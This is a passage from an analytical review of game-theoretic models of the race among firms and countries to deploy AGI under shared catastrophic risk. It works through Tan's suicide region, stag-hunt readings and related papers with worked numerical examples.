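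The fear of missing out depends heavily on how the model divides the losses. When both firms deploy, each has half of the customers and bears half of the loss if the systems are unsafe, so a firm has less to lose from deploying when its rival deploys too. This assumption is plausible for a faulty product that harms its users, but less so for a system that could cause the same damage however many customers it had. If each firm in case B had to bear the full loss of 100, both would lose 10 by deploying together, and a firm that expected its rival to deploy would wait.

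Outsiders may see the three ranges differently from the firms, because the firms pay for only part of the harm. If the total harm is large enough, society is best off when nobody deploys early. A race is then bad for everyone, but the firms' reluctance in case C protects the public, even though they would earn more by overcoming it. Choi and colleagues suggest that a suitable level of liability could align the firms' joint interests with society's, although it would not remove the incentive to preempt.

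The model also depends on firms being able to reverse a deployment. Choi and colleagues note that what a firm learns by deploying early is of no value to the firm if it can't withdraw. In case A, a firm that deployed first and had to bear the losses from an unsafe system in both periods would expect to lose 31.3 instead of gaining 23.8. A firm whose rival had deployed first would still do better by waiting. Neither firm would then deploy early, and a race would start only if the prize were much larger or the risk much smaller.

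## Why might a ruin that everyone shares fail to delay anyone?

Leaving the race protects an actor from a private catastrophe but not from a shared one. In *The Suicide Region* (December 2025, revised May 2026), Tan argues that rivals won't slow down, however terrible the shared ruin would be.

### Going first or going second

In Tan's model, the first of two rivals to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each of them loses D. Only the leader pays the investment cost I:

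leader's expected profit = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's expected profit = SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan expects AGI to give its first owner such an advantage in research, business and war that S is close to zero. With S = 0 and the numbers from the worked case (I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100), the leader's expected payoff is 0.8V − 30, the same as a lone actor's. The follower expects to lose 20, whatever the prize is worth.

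| Value of success (V) | Leader | Follower | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | −20 | −42 |
| 12.5 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| 25 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| 37.5 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 50 | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| 62.5 | +20 | −20 | 0 |

A lone actor would stay out at V = 25. But an actor that lets its rival deploy loses 20 instead of 10, so both would rather deploy first.

To find the preemption threshold, set the two payoffs equal. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, appears on both sides and drops out:

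(1 − S)πV − I = SπV

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

With S = 0, this is 10/0.8 = 12.5. D disappears, which is the cancellation effect, so the rivals time their deployment as if there were no catastrophe to fear.

The loss D cancels out even if the rivals would suffer unequal losses, although Tan assumes equal losses and leaves the unequal case to later work. Each actor compares its own loss if it goes first with its own loss if the rival does. If one would lose 100 and the other 1,000, each still loses the same amount whoever goes first.

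D matters again if an actor would suffer less from a catastrophe that its rival caused. Suppose standing aside lets an actor escape a fraction e of the loss. Its threshold is then (I + e(1 − π)D)/π. If it escapes the whole loss, the threshold is 37.5, as in the private case from the previous section. The threshold falls to 25 if it escapes half the loss and to 12.5 if it escapes none.

### The region where rivals deploy at a loss

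Tan's suicide region runs from the preemption threshold up to the break-even value, or from 12.5 to 37.5 in the worked case. It gets wider as the possible catastrophe gets worse:

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Preemption threshold | Break-even value | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

When D is 1,000 and V is 25, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200. The bigger disaster lowers the expected payoff of each by 180, so leading is still better by 10.

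The last column is the threshold of a social planner, who adds the two rivals' payoffs together. The planner doesn't care how they divide the prize, but counts the loss twice:

planner's threshold = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

An actor that refused to deploy at a loss would therefore still deploy too early. At V = 50, it expects to gain 10 while its rival expects to lose 20. Tan's planner also considers only the two rivals. If outsiders lost another 1,000 in a catastrophe, the planner's threshold would be 312.5 instead of 62.5, before counting any benefits to outsiders.

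If both rivals can deploy while V is still low, and V then rises gradually, one of them deploys as soon as V reaches 12.5. Going first and going second are then equally good, and each rival expects to lose 20. The race in Fudenberg and Tirole's model also ended when the two were equally good, but both firms still made a profit. Tan places today's race between the United States and China inside the suicide region. By his reasoning, someone would have deployed when V reached the bottom of that region, so the placement makes sense only if neither country can deploy AGI yet.

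Two of Tan's formulas need correcting. He writes that the region exists when D is greater than (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π). But neither the preemption threshold nor the break-even value contains V, so V can't determine whether there is a gap between them. In a winner-take-all race, Tan's expression actually gives the D above which deploying loses money at a particular V. At V = 50 it comes to 150, which would wrongly suggest that there is no region when D is 100. The correct condition, for S below one half, is:

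D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the winner takes everything, any positive D is enough. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on Tan's model, reaches the same conclusion for that case. D must be above 16.7 if the follower gets 20 percent of the prize, and above 100 if it gets 40 percent. At 50 percent or more, nobody gains by going first. The region therefore depends on second place being much worse than first, but a large enough catastrophe can reopen it whenever the follower's share is below one half.

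The other mistake is only a reversed sign. Tan measures the region's size as the preemption threshold minus the break-even value and says that this difference increases with D. The break-even value is the larger of the two, so the difference is negative and decreases with D. His conclusion that the region widens still holds, because the break-even value minus the preemption threshold increases by 0.25 for each extra unit of D in the worked case.

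### How much delay does the race destroy?

Tan's safety probability rises with τ (tau), the time spent on safety research before deployment:

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

This makes it possible to express the thresholds as dates. Suppose that λ is 20 percent a year, as in the standard example from the section on waiting for safety, and that V stays at 25. The table shows the first date at which deployment meets each standard, with the chance of ruin at that date:

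| Standard | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first is as good as going second | 2.6 years (60%) | 2.6 years (60%) |
| The leader breaks even | 10.6 years (12%) | 21.1 years (1.5%) |
| The two rivals together break even | 13.5 years (6.7%) | 24.5 years (0.7%) |

The rivals wait two and a half years only because a system that is almost certain to fail isn't worth an investment of 10. Once the chance of success reaches 40 percent, each would rather take the risk itself than let the other take it. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would delay a lone actor by another decade but wouldn't delay the rivals at all.

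These dates depend on Tan's assumption that the alternative to deploying now is a rival deploying now, at the same level of risk. If the rival would have waited another year, standing aside would also have allowed another year of safety research, and the ruin terms would no longer be equal.

The thresholds also leave out option value, as Tan concedes, yet he describes the value of waiting as "effectively zero". This is right for a follower in a winner-take-all race, because once the rival has deployed, the follower has either lost the prize or been ruined and has nothing left to wait for. Before anyone deploys, however, both rivals still hold a valuable option to wait, which the model doesn't measure.

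Including the option to wait would make the effect of competition look larger. With a volatility of 20 percent, a δ of 4 percent and π fixed at 0.8, this option doubles the threshold, to 75 for a lone actor and 125 for the planner. Rivals who deploy at 12.5 therefore give up more than the suicide region suggests. They might also have more reason to hold back together for this reason, which a comparison of leader and follower can't show.

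### The contrast with nuclear weapons

The Cold War is the obvious counterexample, because the prospect of mutual destruction seems to have restrained both sides. Tan answers that a country that didn't launch a nuclear attack could expect to survive. If its weapons could withstand a first strike, its enemy had good reason not to attack either, so waiting was worth about zero rather than −(1 − π)D. The threshold for striking first then has the same formula as the break-even value, except that π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. At π = 0.8 and D = 100, the threshold is again 37.5. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive and π is only 0.1, the threshold is 1,000. A larger D raises it further, which is why deterrence works in this model.

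In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan illustrates the difference with a product that has a 50 percent chance of exploding. No company would normally build it. But if the winner gains supremacy over everyone else, and the explosion would harm everyone, each government treats the danger as an unavoidable part of competing. It races because it sees certain defeat and the loss of its sovereignty as worse than that danger.

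His formula understates that fear. In the model, a follower whose rival succeeds gains nothing and loses nothing. If it instead lost 10, the preemption threshold would fall from 12.5 to 2.5. If it lost more than 12.5, an actor would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from winning.

The nuclear comparison is less convincing, because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will hold back if its opponent does, while an AGI rival will deploy regardless. Both kinds of ruin can fall on everyone, and a country that was certain its enemy was about to launch would also have found little safety in waiting and might have struck first. Tan defends the difference by saying that his model begins when the AGI race is already under way, so a rival accelerates by default and can't be deterred, but this is a claim about how governments behave that the algebra can't establish.

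### Actors who trust themselves more than their rivals

So far AGI has been equally dangerous whoever deploys it. Many developers think their own systems would be safer than a competitor's. If an actor puts its own safety probability at π_self and its rival's at π_rival, then in a winner-take-all race it gains this much by going first:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", meaning the harm the actor believes it would prevent by keeping a more careless rival from deploying. D no longer cancels, and a larger D gives the actor a stronger reason to hurry.

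In the worked case, an actor that puts its own safety probability at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75 has a preemption threshold of 6.25, half the usual figure. If it puts its rival's at 0.7, the threshold is zero. With D at 1,000, a difference of one percentage point between the two probabilities is enough to make the threshold zero. The actor with the greatest incentive to race is therefore one that greatly fears catastrophe and is slightly more confident in itself than in its rival.

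Two rivals can each believe this about the other, and at least one of them must be wrong. Tan connects the problem to the "unilateralist's curse", from a 2016 paper by Bostrom and two colleagues. When several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even if they all mean well.

Tan sees the saviour premium in the public statements of three company heads. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to competitors whose AI he considered misaligned. Sam Altman has defended OpenAI's strategy by arguing that only AGI led by a democratic United States can guard against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's argument fits the formula less well because it is mainly about who will control a working AGI. That makes winning more valuable, or losing worse,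 but it doesn't make D a reason to hurry.

The premium can also be negative, which Tan doesn't discuss. If an actor puts its own safety probability at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8, its threshold rises to 28.6, or to 157 if D is 1,000. Shared ruin can therefore delay an actor that believes its rival is more careful.

### What could a warning shot change?

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", a limited disaster that would frighten governments and companies into slowing down. Tan's examples are a trading program that sets off a worldwide financial crash, a system that cuts off power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid, and terrorists who use openly available models to create a new pathogen. He predicts that such an event would make little difference by itself. People would raise their estimate of D, but D doesn't affect the preemption threshold. If each actor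 also thought itself safer than its rival, the event would speed up the race. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to produce new rules on who pays for failures or who shares in the gains.

This reasoning covers only the size of a catastrophe. An accident would also be evidence about its probability, and π remains in the formula because a leader whose system fails doesn't get the prize. If an accident lowered both rivals' estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, and a race at V = 15 would stop.

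A race at V = 25 would not stop, because the leader would expect to lose 47.5 and the follower 50. In a winner-take-all race, rivals deploy whenever π, the chance of avoiding ruin, is greater than I/V, the investment divided by the prize. At V = 25, they would stop only if they believed the chance of ruin was above 60 percent. If the prize were a hundred times the investment, the threshold would be 99 percent. The relevant investment may also be small by the time of deployment, because both rivals will already have spent most of the research money and can't recover it, whoever goes first. Tan's prediction doesn't follow from the cancellation effect alone, but within his model it is nearly right when the prize is very large.

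### Other ways into a losing race

Concern about such races is older than Tan's model. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI, each of which can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another.

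In more recent models, rivals can race at an expected loss even when the shared ruin doesn't cancel out of their decisions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but makes the resulting system more dangerous. Each firm has some reason to be careful, because its own choice affects the risk. But above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the arrival of AGI has a negative expected value for them.

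A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Wioletta Dziuda said in an account of the research from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

A simplified calculation shows how the number of firms can matter. Suppose that each firm pays 10 to compete and has an equal chance of winning a prize of 100, with π and D still at 0.8 and 100. Each of N firms then expects:

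80/N − 20 − 10

If two firms invest, each expects to gain 10, but if three invest, each expects to lose 3.3. A firm that quit while the other two carried on would expect to lose 20, so all three stay. More firms would have a reason to enter until there were eight, when each would expect to lose 20 whether it invested or stayed out. This calculation keeps the risk constant. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a more fragmented industry also puts more of its resources into speed, so the danger grows with the number of firms.

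Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

### When the most reckless player decides

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, studies a race in which the winner need not be the one that causes the disaster. It opens in 1942, when scientists working on the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He eventually agreed to continue if the chance was no more than about three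 in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely, because the real danger was that the calculations used the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb, for example, was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted.

In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, a level called x. There is an unknown threshold, and if any player exceeds it, everyone is destroyed. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If nobody crosses the threshold, player i wins with probability:

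xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

The exponent α (alpha) measures how decisive an advantage is. If one of two players loosens its restrictions by 10 percent more than the other, its odds of winning are 1.3 to 1 when α is 3, and 17 to 1 when α is 30.

A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it should loosen its restrictions until it matches that rival. This is the same logic as Tan's cancellation effect, but it stops applying once the two are level, because loosening further increases the player's own danger. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, even if some care much less about winning, and only the player that values winning most determines how strict that level can be.

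Complete recklessness is always one equilibrium. If everybody else has abandoned all restrictions, keeping one's own achieves nothing. There may also be a more restrained equilibrium. If the risk rises in a straight line with x, Polborn's formula for the safest one becomes:

odds of catastrophe = αw(N − 1) / (N(N + w))

Here w is the value that the keenest player puts on winning, as a fraction of the loss in a catastrophe. For w = 0.1, which means that being destroyed is ten times as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe is:

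| Number of players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

With two such players and α at 30, each has an expected payoff of −0.39, on a scale where certain destruction is −1. If both had kept to a completely safe level, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.05. If an advantage is decisive enough, the only equilibrium is complete recklessness, however little the players value winning. A lone developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

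The table also shows that two rivals are the most dangerous number, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With more rivals, a slightly bolder choice is less likely to secure victory, while destruction is just as bad for the player who causes it. Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda reaches the opposite conclusion about adding competitors. The earlier model has no fixed pool of resources to divide, and an extra player no more reckless than the others adds no danger. Basing a policy on either result would be unwise without knowing which model fits the AI industry better.

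### When every laboratory adds to the danger

In Gan's racing model, three laboratories share the loss from a catastrophe, and each one's research adds to the chance of it. A laboratory that slows down makes itself safer, so the shared loss still gives it some reason to delay. But it removes only its own part of the danger, while bearing the full cost of its delay and becoming less likely to win the commercial prize.

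Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much one more month reduces the cumulative hazard. A common rule that served all three laboratories would have them delay until another month reduced the hazard by only 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory acting alone stops delaying much earlier, when another month would still reduce it by 8.3 points. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points, and another 0.5 arises because the laboratory controls only a third of the hazard. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize, in which a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent.

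| Situation | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full hazard from its own research | not given | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 69 | 6% |

The two forces reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard is in effect three times as responsive to every reward for speed, including the prize, which is why removing either force reduces the danger so much. With separate research programmes of this kind, more competitors again increase the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories. With four or five, the laboratories put all the computing power they can into research, and the chance is 81 percent.

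Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research, the share assumed in his scenario. He did not estimate it from the behaviour of real companies, so the model can't prove that competition for the prize causes the present pace of AI development. It does show that impatience and shared danger alone would produce a much slower race than the one he assumes. If the prize depended half as strongly on speed, the three laboratories would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

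## Under what conditions does a shared ruin still deter?

The catastrophic loss D drops out of Tan's comparison because an actor that holds back expects its rival to deploy immediately. If the rival might hold back too, waiting gives some protection even against a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the actor waits, and let k be the fraction of D that a failure of the rival's system would cost the actor. Suppose that the winner takes the whole prize, that an actor deploying now is sure to be first, and that nothing happens if both wait. The actor then expects:

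profit from deploying = πV − (1 − π)D − I

profit from waiting = −qk(1 − π)D

Deploying is better when

V > [I + (1 − qk)(1 − π)D] / π

D disappears only if qk equals 1. For a fully shared loss, where k is 1, this means the actor must be certain that its rival will deploy. With the figures from the worked case (I = 10 and π = 0.8), the threshold is:

| qk | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
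| 0.9 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0 | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The threshold equals Tan's preemption threshold when qk is 1 and the break-even value when qk is 0. If the loss is 1,000, an actor that is 90 percent sure its rival will deploy has a threshold three times as high as one that is completely sure.

At V = 25 and D = 100, deploying loses 10 on average, while waiting loses 20 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't. Deploying is therefore better than waiting only if q, the probability the actor assigns to the rival deploying, is above 50 percent. With D at 1,000, q must be above 95 percent. The threshold also rises if the rival might deploy first even when the actor tries to deploy. If both try at once and each has an even chance of being first, the threshold at D = 100 goes from 50 to 67 percent.

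### The suicide region is also a stag hunt

At V = 25 there are two equilibria. If each actor expects the other to deploy, both try to go first, and if each expects the other to wait, both wait. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor would do better to deploy no matter what the other did, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

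Which game the rivals are playing depends on V and D:

| V when D = 100 | V when D = 1,000 | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Below 12.5 | Each waits, whatever its rival does |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | 12.5 to 262.5 | Stag hunt |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | 262.5 to 512.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 62.5 | Above 512.5 | Both would rather race than never deploy |

Tan's suicide region is exactly the range in which the game is a stag hunt. Tan treats the widening of this region as bad news, but within it the rivals could both hold back without either wanting to go ahead alone. At V = 50, raising D from 100 to 1,000 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so a worse catastrophe makes joint waiting possible where it wasn't before, though it doesn't guarantee that the rivals will wait.

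The example with a year of testing gives a similar result. With V = 50, an actor that waits a year learns whether its system is safe, but its rival may deploy in the meantime. Suppose that the rival's deployment ends the contest whether it succeeds or fails. The table shows how likely that deployment can be before the actor should stop waiting:

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Private loss | Shared loss |
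|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 98.5% |

A shared catastrophe deters investment less than a private one, because waiting does not guarantee that the actor escapes the loss. It still deters, because the actor will accept a higher chance of being beaten when the loss is larger.

### A rival that would take its time

D can also matter when the rival is certain to deploy, if it would do so later and more safely. In that case the actor should go first only when

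V > [I + D(π_later − π_now)] / π_now

Suppose safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 20 percent a year, so a 20 percent risk today falls to 16.4 percent in a year. If the rival would wait that year to deploy, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 17 when D is 100, and to 58 when D is 1,000. The algebra is the same as for an actor that thinks its rival is more careful, except that here the rival is safer only because it would deploy later.

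Even if safety does not improve, a catastrophe next year is less bad than one today, because everyone has another year before it. At a yearly discount rate of 10 percent, this alone raises the threshold to 14.8 with D at 100 and to 35 with D at 1,000. Tan's result therefore depends on the rival being ready to deploy almost immediately.

### How the fear of being second works backwards

The best defence of Tan's result is that rivals can't keep waiting if both can foresee a date when deployment will be worthwhile. Tan assumes that safety research eventually removes nearly all the risk. If V stays at 25, D is 100 and the rate of progress is still 20 percent, a lone actor would break even after 10.6 years. Soon after that, each rival would want to deploy even if it thought the other never would.

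Just before that date, an actor knows that its rival is about to move, so q is close to 1. Going first is then better than going second, even at a small loss. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each rival plans to move slightly before the other, so the first deployment shifts earlier, to 2.6 years, when the chance of ruin is still 60 percent.

In that model, both firms can act at any instant. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, studied the case where they can act only on discrete dates. Each set of dates has exactly one equilibrium in which the firms use the same strategy. As the dates get closer together, that equilibrium approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's race.

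In the AI case, the gap between the dates matters because safety improves during it. Suppose that the two rivals take turns, so that an actor that passes up its chance must let some time go by before the other can deploy. The table shows the earliest time at which either would deploy, with the chance of ruin at that point, ignoring discounting:

| Time between turns | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
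| None | 2.6 years (60%) | 2.6 years (60%) |
| One month | 2.9 years (56%) | 5.1 years (36%) |
| Three months | 3.4 years (50%) | 8.0 years (20%) |
| One year | 5.3 years (35%) | 13.1 years (7%) |

If a rival can respond instantly, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, as Tan says. But with a year between turns, making the catastrophe ten times worse delays deployment by almost eight years. Even a one-month gap is enough for the size of the catastrophe to matter.

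The argument also depends on deployment becoming profitable at some future date, from which the rivals can reason backwards. If V stayed at 25 and the risk stayed at 20 percent, deployment would never become profitable and the rivals could wait indefinitely. The same is true if research can't remove all the danger and the catastrophe is bad enough. Suppose the risk can never fall below 5 percent. With D at 100, deployment still eventually becomes profitable, and joint waiting unravels. With D at 1,000, a lone actor would need the risk to fall to 1.5 percent before deploying, which never happens, so joint waiting remains stable. Progress in safety therefore gives the rivals a reason to wait, but it can also start a race today by making deployment profitable at a future date.

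Rivals in a winner-take-all AI race would find it hard to keep an agreement to wait until the system is safe, then deploy on the same day and compete. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms can sometimes keep such an agreement, but Steg shows that this relies on firms responding instantly. If firms can move only on separate dates, each gains slightly by moving one date before the agreed one, so the agreement holds only if firms ignore very small gains. In the AI race the gain isn't small. At V = 50 and a risk of 3 percent, an actor that jumps ahead expects a payoff of 35.5, while its rival expects to lose 3.

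The unravelling argument is therefore strongest late in a race, when both sides have a system ready, can act within days, and expect deployment to become profitable soon. It is weaker while deployment is years away, or if nobody knows whether the danger can be removed.

### The RAND model and Tan's reply

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of them is certain to reach AGI.

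The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries pay a shared cost c if either of them accelerates. When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings an expected advantage of (0.5 − x)(A − B) but adds the cost c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

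(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the shared cost c is larger than the advantage of accelerating alone, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a stag hunt. If A = 50, B = 0 and x = 0.25, that advantage is 12.5. Both countries then accelerate when the shared cost is 5, but when it is 20 they can either both accelerate or both hold back.

The model contains Tan's cancellation effect as a special case. If the other country accelerates, c is payable whatever one does, so it drops out and accelerating is always better. If q is the chance that the other accelerates, a country should accelerate when

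(0.5 − x)(A − B) > (1 − q)c

In the example, a country should accelerate only if q is above 37.5 percent when the shared cost is 20, and only if q is above 94 percent when the cost is 200. Tan's model has the same pattern once the rival's behaviour is uncertain.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice countries make before a race, while his own model starts later and in effect sets q at 1. His model may be a fair account of how governments think after years of competition, and if it is, neither country gains by stopping alone. But countries can also end up racing in a stag hunt, so the fact that both are accelerating doesn't show that they would break a joint halt. Fast research is also weak evidence that a government would deploy a finished system at an expected loss.

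Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round, with a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive in that round. Until it arrives, both earn something from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < extra return from restraint

The extra return is what a country earns per round when both hold back, minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and the shared cost is 5, restraint must earn at least 0.83 more per round than accelerating alone. It might easily earn less than accelerating, because a country that accelerates gets better products to sell. If acceleration earned 1 more per round, the shared cost would have to exceed 21.5 instead of 12.5 before restraint became stable.

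Restraint is easier to sustain if both countries will accelerate permanently as soon as either does. In the same example, with a shared loss of only 5 and an extra 1 per round for accelerating alone, restraint is stable even if two racing countries earn as much per round as two patient ones. A country that accelerates first gets the extra 1 for only one round, because its rival then accelerates too. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

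Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper begins with a game in which the United States and China do best by sabotaging each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do destabilizing new weapons and the threat of preemptive strikes. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time. In both papers, however, a large enough shared danger helps cooperation.

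### Above what risk does joint restraint become possible?

Several philosophers and policy researchers have argued that the AI race is already a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the reasons for racing to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, that country's rivals might go to war to stop it, and the winner might lose control of the system or use it to undermine democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that care most about survival should prefer mutual restraint.

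Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate a similar argument with numbers. Two countries that don't race get 5 each, while a country that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. Restraint can be stable with these payoffs only because racing alone is, by assumption, worse than neither country racing. Anyone who thinks winning is worth more than 5 has no reason to accept the conclusion.

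*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this assumption easier to examine by calculating how likely doom must be to deter developers. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that the threat of mutual destruction can't restrain AGI developers as it restrained nuclear powers. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people worried about AI safety think building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. Ash therefore thought deterrence would require a chance of doom well above 50 percent.

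In the essay's model, winning is worth W, losing to the rival's safe AI costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs both sides D. If neither builds, nothing happens. A country that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back if the risk is above

critical risk = W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the critical risk is 50 percent. It is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A single decision-maker facing a now-or-never choice would use the same cutoff, because an actor that expects its rival to wait is in effect deciding alone.

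The essay also finds that the critical risk doesn't depend on how much a country would suffer by losing. This is correct, but a country that fears losing needs less evidence that its rival is cheating before it joins the race. The table takes the case where doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. It shows how likely the rival must be to build before a country should build too:

| Risk of doom | Losing costs as much as winning gains | Losing costs five times as much |
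|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 67% | 40% |
| 50% | 89% | 73% |

At a risk of 11 percent, just above the critical level, an agreement is possible in theory but a slight suspicion could destroy it, whereas at 50 percent both countries could tolerate a great deal of doubt. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible by their own estimates. That may be true, but at the lower end of those estimates cooperation would be very fragile.

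The ratio of doom to victory is also open to dispute. In the discussion below the essay, one reader argued that superintelligence could let someone who would otherwise die of old age live almost forever. Bostrom's figures would put the critical risk at 97 percent, while Jones's calculations for a society that expects only faster growth put it at about 5 percent when γ is 2. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about which game they were playing.

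The essay adds that a stronger result is possible if the losing side's AI could also cause the catastrophe. Joining the race would then increase the danger even when the rival was already racing. If the risk were high enough, each country would hold back no matter what the other did.

### When would a moratorium serve a country's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries deciding whether to race to develop superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe causes a loss of C, measured on the same scale, which both countries bear. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

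Three other things affect the decision. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The capability gap measures how far ahead one country is, on a scale where racing adds 0.15. The uncertainty σ measures how loosely the result depends on capability. If two evenly matched countries both pause or both race, each wins half the time.

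The formulas in the paper's appendix give these values of C for two evenly matched countries:

| Winner's advantage | σ | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

The middle range is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above it is what they call Safe Harmony, where each country should pause even if it knows the other is racing. This seems to contradict Tan, because a shared catastrophe deters a country even when its rival is certain to race.

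A shared ruin still deters in this model because a country that "pauses" keeps developing superintelligence, slowly and carefully, and can still win. Against an equal rival that races, it wins 18 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 32 percent when σ is 0.2. Each of those wins replaces a risky system with a safe one. If a pausing country had no chance of winning, C would cancel out against a racing rival and Safe Harmony would disappear. The model therefore supports careful development more than it supports the complete prohibition on superintelligence discussed in the paper's opening pages.

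Roussel and colleagues find that a higher σ favours a pause. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the countries always succeeds, and σ affects only which one. The result therefore means that countries have less reason to race when extra speed makes less difference to who wins.

A lead can also let both countries pause without trusting each other at a lower C. Suppose one country is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than racing would add, with a winner's advantage of 1 and σ at 0.1. Both countries race if C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause without needing trust, because the leader would pause anyway and the laggard's best response is to do the same. If neither country were ahead, a pause would need trust until C reached 8.9.

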